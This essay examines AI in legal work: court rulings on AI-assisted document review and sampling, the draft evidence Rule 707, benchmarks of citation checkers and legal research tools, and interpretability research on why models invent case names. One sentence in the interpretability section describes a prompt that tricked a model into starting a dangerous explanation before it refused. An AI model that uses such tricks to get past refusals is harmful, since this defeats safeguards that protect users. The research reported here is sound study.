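The plaintiffs did ask for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions, but Beeler denied the request. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), she held that a party must show a specific deficiency in the other side's production before it can investigate how that side searched. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents LinkedIn was putting through the tool, which was 204,444 after LinkedIn narrowed the collection with 25 search strings.

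ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that this puts the plaintiffs in an awkward position, because only the producing party has the data to measure elusion. The plaintiffs would first have to find some other sign of trouble, such as a missing thread they know existed. *Schulte* is weaker support for sampling than the older cases because Beeler accepted that LinkedIn was taking samples but did not require it to disclose the results. LinkedIn's lawyers still have to sign under Rule 26(g), and ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, the "reasonable inquiry" behind that signature consists of the prompts, the sampling and the validation records.

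Two days after Beeler signed her order, Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district went further. He ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) a random sample of 300 documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). The FTC suspected that Uber's lawyers were training their TAR software with too narrow an idea of what was responsive, because they had marked only about 10 percent of documents responsive. Uber replied that the rate was low because its search terms were broad. Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data". If even 1 percent of the documents marked non-responsive were in fact responsive, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall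 target from 75 to 85 percent, because the production deadline was 11 days away.

Parties can also agree to much more disclosure than a judge would order. In *James v. Cerebras*, the protocol that a California magistrate judge entered on July 7 requires each side to identify the AI model, its version and where it runs. Each side must also disclose every prompt, and any later change to a prompt within three business days. They must sample the documents that the AI excludes, at 95 percent confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and they expect elusion of no more than 3 percent (eDiscovery Today, *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, 2026). A review can meet that ceiling and still miss many of the relevant documents. In the example of 100,000 documents, elusion of 3 percent would mean 2,700 missed documents and recall of about 75 percent.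 In the variant with only 1,000 relevant documents found, recall would be about 25 percent.

A protocol in the federal employment commission's suit against Tesla avoids this weakness because it calls for a statistically sound way to measure recall itself, according to TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc*. Courts outside the United States have been more cautious about removing people from review. In December 2025 a British tribunal hearing *Gormsen v. Meta* declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review, but it described the technology as a supplement to human review, subject to rigorous checks, ComplexDiscovery reports.

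Generative tools also write explanations of their decisions, which older classifiers did not. For each document, Relativity aiR gives a rationale for its decision and a "consideration" against it. Berman and colleagues expect disputes over whether opponents can see this text, which would help opponents choose which documents to question. However, a rationale is a self-explanation, and Young's experiments with hints give reason to doubt that self-explanations always mention what changed an answer. Rationales could also make a validation sample less reliable, because a lawyer who reads a persuasive case that an email is irrelevant before labeling it is no longer doing the blind review that Gilbert ordered.

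### What a random sample can miss

Sampling gives a good estimate of how much a tool misses overall, but it is a poor way to find small groups of important documents. Suppose 40 of the 90,000 rejected documents are emails in which two sales managers fixed prices under the code word "picnic". A random sample of 1,500 has about a 51 percent chance of containing none of them, and estimated recall would still be near 90 percent.

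This is where a mechanistic explanation could help document review most, for the same reason that it could improve the test on contracts with missing headings. If researchers showed that the model's decisions depended heavily on a feature for explicit talk of prices, the lawyers would know to look for emails that discuss prices indirectly. But they also have simpler options, such as asking witnesses about code words, searching the managers' emails separately, or adding disguised emails to a test. Some gaps can also be identified without examining the inside of the model. The *Cerebras* protocol requires the parties to list the kinds of documents that the AI does not analyze, such as images, spreadsheets and badly scanned pages, and to explain how they will review those.

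### Why sampling fails for citations

Suppose a brief has 60 citations, one of them false, and the lawyer checks 20 at random. The lawyer will miss the false one two times in three, because 40 of the 60 citations go unchecked. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the lawyer would have to check 57, which is hardly less work than checking all 60.

Sampling works better when a brief has many false citations. In *Flycatcher*, 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. If Feldman had looked up 20 of them at random, the chance of missing every fake would have been about 1 in 750. The sample would almost certainly have shown him that something was badly wrong, but he would still have had to look up the other 40, because a sample can't show that a brief is free of false citations.

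More importantly, the duties differ. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry, proportionate to the case, into a mass of documents that nobody could read in full. Missing about 900 documents can be an acceptable result of such an inquiry. The duty of candor applies to each statement, so a lawyer who knows that one of 60 citations is false cannot leave it in, even if the other 59 are right. A lawyer may accept the contract summaries in Formal Opinion 512 after testing a sample, as with the documents, but the duty of candor applies to any summary the lawyer repeats to a judge.

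There are practical reasons for treating document review differently from citation checking. A lawyer can look up 60 cases in a few hours, but a team could take months to read 100,000 documents. A missed document is also an omission from a large set that the other side knows is imperfect, whereas each citation is an assertion that the judge may rely on.

The line between the duties is not perfectly sharp. An accepted error rate covers only unknown errors. A lawyer who discovers that the software missed a crucial email can't keep quiet about it, even if the review achieved 90 percent recall, because Rule 26(e) requires parties to correct a response that they learn is materially incomplete. Privileged documents are an intermediate case. A lawyer must protect all of them, but some will slip through in a production of 100,000 documents. Courts deal with this partly by limiting the consequences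 of the mistake. Under the *Cerebras* protocol, accidentally producing a privileged document does not waive the privilege. Nothing similar protects a lawyer who signs a brief that cites an invented case, although California will allow 21 days to correct it before a sanction.

### When the machine's conclusion is the evidence

In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs also argued that MSL's software had to meet the standard for expert testimony. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* require judges to screen such testimony for reliability before a jury hears it. Peck held that neither applies to how lawyers search for documents. Whether a jury may see an email depends on the email itself, for example on whether it is hearsay, and not on how a lawyer found it.

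The position is different when a party wants the jury to believe the machine's own conclusion. In a malpractice case, a patient might offer an AI diagnostic report as evidence that the doctor missed a disease. A physician who testified to the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702, but if the patient submits the report alone, the court has no expert witness to screen.

The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the published text, which Law360 reproduced, a judge could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The evidence would have to help the judge or jury decide the case, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts. The draft exempts "basic scientific instruments".

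None of these requirements expressly calls for an account of a model's internals. Judges applying *Daubert* consider, among other factors, whether a method has been tested and how often it errs, so performance testing is directly relevant. The last requirement is harder to meet with an error rate alone. A program may read 97 percent of scans correctly and still have misread this patient's scan, perhaps because of a shadow from an implant. Someone would have to connect the program's overall accuracy to the particular case.

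The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the draft as redundant, arguing that the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) objected instead that Rule 702 uses "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses", and wanted the committee to write standards for machines rather than leaving every judge to adapt that vocabulary.

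Rule 707 is still a draft and does not bind anyone. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised it but recommended no action for the time being, according to the committee's *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026). The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was necessary, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

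Proskauer writes that the rule would extend to AI-assisted discovery tools. That seems too broad if it includes ordinary document review, because a party that produces an email does not offer the software's score as evidence. Proskauer could be right about a party that does offer the scores as evidence, for example to persuade a jury that only 2 percent of a company's emails discussed safety.

### London's argument from medicine

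Judges accepted TAR without a worked-out theory of why a good record should be enough. The philosopher Alex John London (2019) offers one for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. People often expect experts both to be right and to justify their recommendations by showing how they follow from knowledge of causes and the principles of the field. A machine learning system that only finds patterns in data can't provide this justification, so the critics London answers argue that doctors should not rely on it even when it is accurate.

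London replies that medicine often fails to meet this standard itself. Doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without knowing how they worked. In summarizing the argument, *The Deception of Certainty* recounts that some treatments with a convincing causal theory turned out to be wrong. Careful testing has often been a better guide than the theory meant to explain the results. If doctors may prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, they may also use an opaque program that has passed a rigorous test. Insisting on an explanation could lead doctors to choose a less accurate tool and harm patients.

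Document review is a close parallel. Lawyers had a plausible account of why keyword searches should work, but Blair and Maron's searchers found only a fifth of the relevant documents. Human reviewers can say why they rejected an email, yet they disagree with one another on a quarter or more of documents. Measured recall is better evidence that a review worked than either kind of explanation.

One objection is that test results carry over to new settings less well for software than for drugs. Researchers often expect a drug that worked in a trial to have a similar effect elsewhere. A machine learning model can do much worse when the data change, even at another hospital in the same city, according to a passage quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. If the second hospital uses different scanners or treats older patients,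 its doctors would be relying on a test done under different conditions from their own.

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* adds that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because users need to know something about how they work to control the ways the machines can fail. This is a fair point, but it supports requiring only a modest understanding. A radiographer has to know how a badly positioned patient affects an image, but doesn't have to trace the cause of each pixel. Similarly, a lawyer would need to know that a review tool reads only extracted text and so misses what is in a photograph.

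The objection about new settings has little force against a test like the one in *Broiler Chicken*, because the lawyers there draw the sample from the same documents they are about to certify, after the software has reviewed them. The result can go out of date if the client finds another 50,000 emails or the lawyers rewrite the prompt, but then they can draw a new sample. A vendor's figure for recall in other lawsuits would deserve much less trust, since those cases involved different companies and different ways of talking about business.

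Legal research is closer to the second hospital, because a new question may concern a statute that no earlier test covered. London's argument justifies relying on the tool only to the extent that the new question resembles the tested ones, and the lawyer often has no good way to judge how similar they are.

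## Automated citation checkers and their error rates

A lawyer who cannot judge how well a research tool will handle a new question can still check each authority it cites, and software can do part of that work. A citation checker compares the citations in a brief with a database of court opinions and flags those that look wrong. Checkers also make mistakes, so a lawyer who relies on one needs to know how often it fails and on which kinds of error.

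### Invented citations in newer models

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) first tested whether better models were making such checks unnecessary. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model the same 92 requests for legal documents, reconstructed from filings in which AI had invented citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page belonged to a case with a different name.

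In one experiment, GPT-3.5 got about 25 percent of its citations wrong. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The experiment doesn't cover the models of late 2026 or measure how often models cite real cases for the wrong point. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Obscure cases take longer to check, so checking can take more work even when the error rate falls.

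### A test with planted errors

Liu and colleagues then built a test for the checkers, using five kinds of error found in real filings. A citation may match no case, like the *Graham v. Nyquist* that a self-represented plaintiff cited in Nevada. It may combine the name of one case with the volume and page of another. The pincite, the exact page that supports the point, may be wrong. A quotation may not appear in the opinion, as happened when a Colorado plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court. Or the case may be real but not support the argument. In a Pennsylvania suit, a defense lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a defamation rule that the opinion does not contain.

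Most of the test consists of 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. For example, they changed a page number from 514 to 511, or replaced a word or two of a quotation with synonyms. They also added 300 statements of case holdings that older models had written for an earlier study, and checked each by hand against Westlaw. Only 42 were right. In total, the test has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them contain an error.

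The main checker is an AI agent that works through an excerpt as follows:

1. The model lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, and its current assessment of each: correct, hallucinated or pending.
2. It chooses one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, opening an opinion, searching the opinion's text or searching the web.
3. It reads the result and updates the list.
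4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has settled every item or used up 30 steps.

In one run, GPT-5 searched CourtListener for an unpublished 2006 decision, *Walters v. Benedict College*, and found nothing. The model left the item pending and searched the web, where it found a federal court filing that quoted the same citation. It then rightly marked *Walters* as correct.

### What an F1 score of 68.8 percent means

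The F1 score combines recall, here the share of planted errors that a checker flagged, with precision, the share of its flags that were right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two, so a checker can't get a high score by flagging everything. If a checker flagged every citation and a quarter of them were wrong, its recall would be 100 percent and its precision 25 percent, but its F1 would be only 40 percent.

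Anthropic's agent Claude Code had the highest F1, 68.8 percent, running the model Claude Opus 4.8 with its own planning method. Its precision was 76.1 percent and its recall 62.8 percent. The researchers' own agent did best with GPT-5, with a precision of 40.8 percent, a recall of 84.4 percent and an F1 of 55.0 percent. Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2 percent of the errors in the same excerpts.

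For every 100 planted errors, Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20 false alarms, while the GPT-5 agent found 84 and raised about 122. A lawyer might reasonably prefer the GPT-5 agent despite its lower F1. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, but a missed error can lead to a sanction, and F1 gives missed errors no extra weight.

Precision would also be lower on most real briefs, because errors are rarer in them than in the test. Claude Code raised very roughly one false alarm for every 16 sound citations. In a brief with 60 citations, one of them false, it would raise about four false alarms and have perhaps a 63 percent chance of flagging the false one. Checking 20 citations at random would catch the false one only a third of the time. Still, a lawyer could not responsibly file the brief in reliance on Claude Code's check.

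The chance of catching an error depends heavily on its type. The table gives the percentage of each type that the two agents caught.

| Planted error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | 100 | 93.5 | A database lookup |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100 | 83.8 | A database lookup |
| Wrong page | 52.8 | 3.6 | A copy with the official page numbers |
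| Altered quotation | 95.2 | 71.7 | A search of the opinion's text |
| Case does not support the point | 83.2 | 66.4 | Reading the case |

Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented authority is the hardest error to detect, but both agents caught wrong page numbers much less often than they caught misrepresented authority. Misrepresentation matters more, since a judge who turns to page 511 instead of 514 will probably still find the right passage.

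Some of these figures may overstate the checkers' accuracy. The researchers made up cases by using the names of case reporters that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. A model is more likely to invent a case like *Harlan*, with a real reporter and a plausible volume. Most of the 416 misrepresentations came from the older models' statements of holdings, where a checker that flagged every statement would have been right 86 percent of the time.

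### Why a real case is harder to check than an invented one

A checker can confirm that a case exists by comparing its name, volume and page with a record. Checking whether the case supports an argument requires interpreting what it means. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) says that an authority justifies a legal claim only if it exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current, has the legal status the writer gives it, and supports the proposition. A dissent can fail this test even if it contains the exact words quoted.

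Part of the difficulty may be finding the opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, avoided that problem by giving the models the full text. They studied explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". Guided by examples from real briefs, an AI model wrote 849 accurate notes about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The model then wrote false versions. Some contradicted the opinion, such as by changing "affirmed" to "reversed" or attributing the majority's holding to a dissent. Others added details that were not in the opinion, such as a plausible sentence length or a precedent that the court did not cite.

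Seven models sorted the resulting 3,396 notes into supported, refuted and not found. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97 percent of the time, though the researchers had also used it to build the dataset, which may have helped it. Across all seven, the models accepted as supported 4.3 percent of the notes that the opinion contradicted and 15.4 percent of the notes that had no basis in the opinion. The error rate on notes with no basis ranged from 3.67 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

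A checker can find a contradiction in one sentence of the opinion, but it has to read the whole opinion to be sure that something is missing. Demir and Canbaz also examined the 27 notes that fooled at least six models and found that the models often relied on prior knowledge of the law. One note described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gave only the statute number, but most models accepted the description because it matched what that statute covers.

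The habit that produced that note is dangerous when a brief attributes a correct rule to a case that never stated it, though a practicing lawyer might call the note itself harmless because it is accurate. Because the rule is correct, the false attribution can get past the model that wrote the sentence, the model that checks it and probably a tired lawyer as well.

### Gaps in the case databases

Checkers also fail when they cannot get the documents. In the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, 2,854 of 27,949 distinct citations, about 10 percent, were missing from CourtListener. Most of these used identification numbers from Westlaw or Lexis, which the free database often cannot match to a case even when it has the opinion.

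The test included 132 correct citations of this sort. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9 percent of them because it treated any citation missing from the database as invented. GPT-5 and Claude Code looked for other evidence and so flagged fewer, 25.0 percent and 10.9 percent respectively. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, which can confirm that the case is real but doesn't check the identification number.

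Missing page numbers explain much of the poor performance on pincites. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and 19.9 percent of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Even a better model could not check pincites to those opinions, because it would have nothing to compare them with.

These gaps most affect people without a lawyer, who seldom have a subscription. The US federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers nearly all court decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could assume that anyone can check a case with "a simple search on CanLII".

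The length of briefs is another limit. The GPT-5 agent ran out of steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts, partly because it kept repeating failed searches. Half of the excerpts had no more than two citations, whereas the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000.

### Tests of commercial research tools

Lawyers who pay for a legal research product may expect it to need less checking. Vendors have encouraged this, some by promising hallucination-free citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products between March and May 2024 with 202 questions, including bar exam questions, questions on which courts disagree, and questions built on a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 percent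 of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low partly because it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the U.S. Supreme Court, which no state court can do.

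These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study does not cover the products that followed, Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. Independent researchers do not seem to have published a test of either on legal research. The testing company Vals AI tested other AI tools in 2025 on 200 questions about U.S. law, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders were absent. The test compared ChatGPT and three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with human lawyers. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports that the AI tools averaged 80 percent on accuracy and the lawyers 71 percent. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, by an average of nine percentage points.

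The newest results are for general models equipped with search tools. Practicing lawyers wrote the questions for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) and listed the items a correct answer must contain, usually about ten. A model passes a question only if its answer includes every item, as judged by another AI model. On November 5, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, passing 55.77 percent of the questions.

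Many of the 44 percent of its answers that failed were good answers with something missing, rather than hallucinations. Because an answer passes only if every item is right, a model that gets each of ten items right 94 percent of the time, independently, passes only 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 percent, of the questions. An omission can still hurt a client, and a citation checker would not detect it, because every citation in the answer could be correct. Models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile conflicting authorities, with an average pass rate of 20.7 percent, compared with 28.4 percent overall.

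Vendors also test their own tools. Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns Westlaw, has a benchmark called CoCoBench. In one task, an agent receives an antitrust complaint, researches possible defenses and writes a memo for the client. This task is closer to real work than a bar exam question is, but a firm choosing a product should give less weight to a test that the seller designed.

### How well people catch the errors

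Most rules assume that a human check will catch what the software missed. The evidence is mostly indirect, but it suggests that people miss errors too. When Liu and colleagues looked into the GPT-5 agent's apparent false alarms, they found more than ten real mistakes that lawyers had made in the original appeals court briefs and that nobody had corrected before filing. One brief cited volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* instead of volume 276. The agent found these mistakes, like the planted ones, without any account of how they arose.

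Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In the Stanford-led study by Magesh and colleagues, a fourth reviewer independently assessed 48 answers that one of three others had already labeled as correct, incomplete or hallucinated. The fourth reviewer agreed with the original label on 41 of the 48 (85.4 percent). These reviewers had written criteria and knew they were looking for errors, so a lawyer skimming a draft the night before a deadline would probably do worse.

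The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes such a failure. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with 40 years of experience, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, which drafted an appeal brief. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft. The brief he filed cited real authorities, but three of its quotations were invented and it misrepresented two cases. It said the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld that sentence. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant, so a quick look at the outcome would have seemed to confirm the citation, but the reason for the ruling was unrelated to Howe's argument.

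The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. They also rejected the idea that using a reputable product changes a lawyer's duties, writing that competence and candor "apply no matter the tools attorneys use". Howe spent his six hours improving the brief, which is a different task from comparing it with the cases.

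### What a lawyer can leave to a checker

A plain database lookup involves no language model. If CourtListener has a case with the right name at the right volume and page, the case exists. If it finds nothing, the lawyer has to look elsewhere before concluding that the case is fake. A text search can also confirm a quotation, provided the database has the full opinion. To find out whether a later court has overturned the case, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the Free Law Project is still building a free one, so for now lawyers usually need a paid subscription. Hicks also warns that the project's lookup tool cannot check whether a case supports the point it is cited for, which "still takes a careful read".

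When an AI agent marks a citation as correct, a lawyer who accepts that result is relying on a model's output. The agent may have had good evidence, such as the opinion itself, or weaker evidence, such as the filing that quoted *Walters*. Finding a citation somewhere on the web proves little, because invented cases now appear in thousands of filings and in the articles about them. A lawyer should therefore check the agent's evidence as well as its conclusion.

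Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, a checker with a known error rate might justify lighter review of an internal memo. Both that opinion and California's SB 574 call for lawyers to check court filings themselves, even if an automated checker has already reviewed them.

A checker is still useful as a second reader. Suppose a careful lawyer misses 10 percent of misrepresented cases, the GPT-5 agent misses 17 percent, and their mistakes are independent. If both check every case separately, they will both miss only about 1.7 percent of the errors. If the lawyer reads only the cases that the agent flags, about 25 percent of the errors will get through, compared with 10 percent if the lawyer reads every case without the agent.

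The assumption of independence is too generous, because subtle errors are hard for everyone to catch. It is least plausible when the same model writes and checks the brief. Using a different model should help, since only eight of the 3,396 notes in Demir and Canbaz's test fooled all seven models, though 290 fooled at least three. The lawyer should also read the cases before looking at the agent's report, for the same reason that the *Broiler Chicken* order required a blind review.

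## Internal signals that a model is inventing a name

Citation checkers need a finished brief and a database of opinions. Some researchers are working on a warning that could come earlier and without a database, based on activity inside the model that differs between names it learned about in training and names it is making up. This is probably the best case for mechanistic evidence in legal work, because researchers have found features that seem to track this difference, and changing those features changed the model's answers. Others have built probes that flag invented names while the model is still writing.

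### How researchers find features

Reading a model's activations one number at a time reveals little. Each number tends to respond to many unrelated things, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers for. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in a more readable form. It works in two steps:

a = f(x·W₁ + b₁)

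x̂ = a·W₂ + b₂

The first step turns the activations x into a much longer list a, and the function f sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The second step tries to rebuild x from a. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in a)

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each x as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is a candidate feature, and many respond to something a person can name.

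Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is active, so the name is a guess that needs testing. A feature active on "Michael Joordan" might respond to unknown people or only to spelling mistakes. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and date its use on models with billions of parameters to about 2024. They list known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

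### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied sparse autoencoders to two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

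The researchers measured how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 90 percent of unknown names and 5 percent of known ones would have a separation score of 0.85. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of name, to find features that distinguished known from unknown names in all four. In the 2B model, the best "unknown" feature was active on a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up title based on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine".

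The researchers also tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended, and the "unknown" features were more active on these too. The songs were real, so the features seem to track whether a model has learned about something, not whether it exists. If the same holds for case law, a genuine opinion from last month would activate these features much as an invented one would.

To find out whether the features affected the answers, the researchers changed them. They asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it declined to answer. When they added the "unknown" direction d to the activations,

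x_new = x + αd

the model declined almost every question. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write in that direction, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

They also found part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact, certain later components, called attention heads, read from the name in the question and carry the fact to where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less even to a known name, which made it harder for the model to retrieve what it had learned.

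These experiments tested causation, but they required adding a direction about twice as large as the model's activations. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments did not include court cases.

### The default refusal and how it fails

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates some of the model's computations as well as describing its activations. For a given answer, they traced which features had influenced which others and drew the result as a graph. Since the graph describes the transcoder's approximation, they tested its predictions by changing features in the real model.

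Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a person asks the assistant a question. A question about Michael Batkin, a name the model had not learned, also activates "unknown name" features that reinforce the refusal. A question about Michael Jordan's sport instead activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

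The researchers tested this account with the following changes.

| Question | Usual reply | Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | A refusal | Strengthen "known answer" features | A seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes a word of uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" features | No refusal |
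| A paper by Josh Batson | A refusal | Strengthen "known answer" features | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he did not write | Weaken "known answer" features substantially | Eventually, a refusal |

The question about Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, is the most like one a lawyer would ask. The model credited him with a famous paper by other people. Its "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the refusal. The model had learned enough about Karpathy to activate those features without having learned enough to answer correctly.

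The researchers did not expect the result in the third row of the table. They also needed very strong changes to get clear effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. More generally, their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes. The Karpathy experiment shows that suppressed refusals can cause a false citation, but not how many false citations arise this way.

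### What this could mean for case names

Lindsey and colleagues did not test court cases either, so applying their account to legal research is an analogy. Suppose a lawyer asks for Fifth Circuit decisions that hold a shipper liable for damaged freight. The court and the subject both appear often in the training data, so they might activate "known answer" features and suppress the refusal. The model would then begin an answer that needs a case name. If it had not learned a suitable case, the most likely tokens might produce *Harlan v. Coastal Freight Co.*

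On this account, the refusal is suppressed before the model writes the name *Harlan*. Features for unknown names might become active once it has written the name, but by then it is mid-sentence. In another of the Anthropic experiments, a prompt tricked the model into starting a dangerous explanation, and the model began to refuse only when it reached a new sentence. A model may similarly finish a citation it has started.

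The analogy suggests that two requests that look alike to a lawyer carry different risks. "What did *Harlan* hold?" contains an unfamiliar name, so the model may well refuse to answer. "Find me a case that holds this" contains only familiar things, so a refusal is less likely. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an observation that fits the first half of this prediction. The researchers needed legal answers that contained errors, and they asked about landmark cases because models often refused to discuss less famous ones.

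A firm could test the prediction without access to activations. It could send a research tool 100 questions of each type and look up every case in the replies. If requests for supporting cases produced many more invented cases, the firm could use that finding in its training and its choice of prompts. The firm would get the idea for the test from the mechanistic account, but it would be relying on the results.

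### Probes that work while the model writes

Obeso and colleagues tried to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers, token by token. They wrote thousands of prompts on medicine, science, history and other subjects, including 500 about landmark American cases and about 1,000 that asked for references. After a model answered, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each name, date or citation and labeled it as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The researchers counted unsupported and unverifiable items as invented.

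They then trained a linear probe on the activations h from a layer near the end of the model. For each token, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b come from training and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The score of a whole name is the highest score of any of its tokens, since often only one part is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may lie entirely in the last two digits. A stronger version of the probe also adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers, known as LoRA adapters.

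The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on the test set that included legal and citation prompts. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Method | AUC | Inventions caught when it wrongly flags 10% of supported items |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten resampled continuations | 0.68 | 29% |
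| Improbability of the chosen tokens | 0.73 | 34% |
| Spread of the probabilities for the next token | 0.74 | 37% |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 70% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.93 | 78% |

The three weaker methods measure how uncertain the model's output is. The probes did much better, which suggests that the activations contain information about errors that is missing from the output probabilities. Asking the model directly was also less reliable than using probes. When the researchers asked two Llama models whether a sentence from their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Schwartz tried the same kind of check on a smaller scale with *Varghese*, and his result was only slightly worse.

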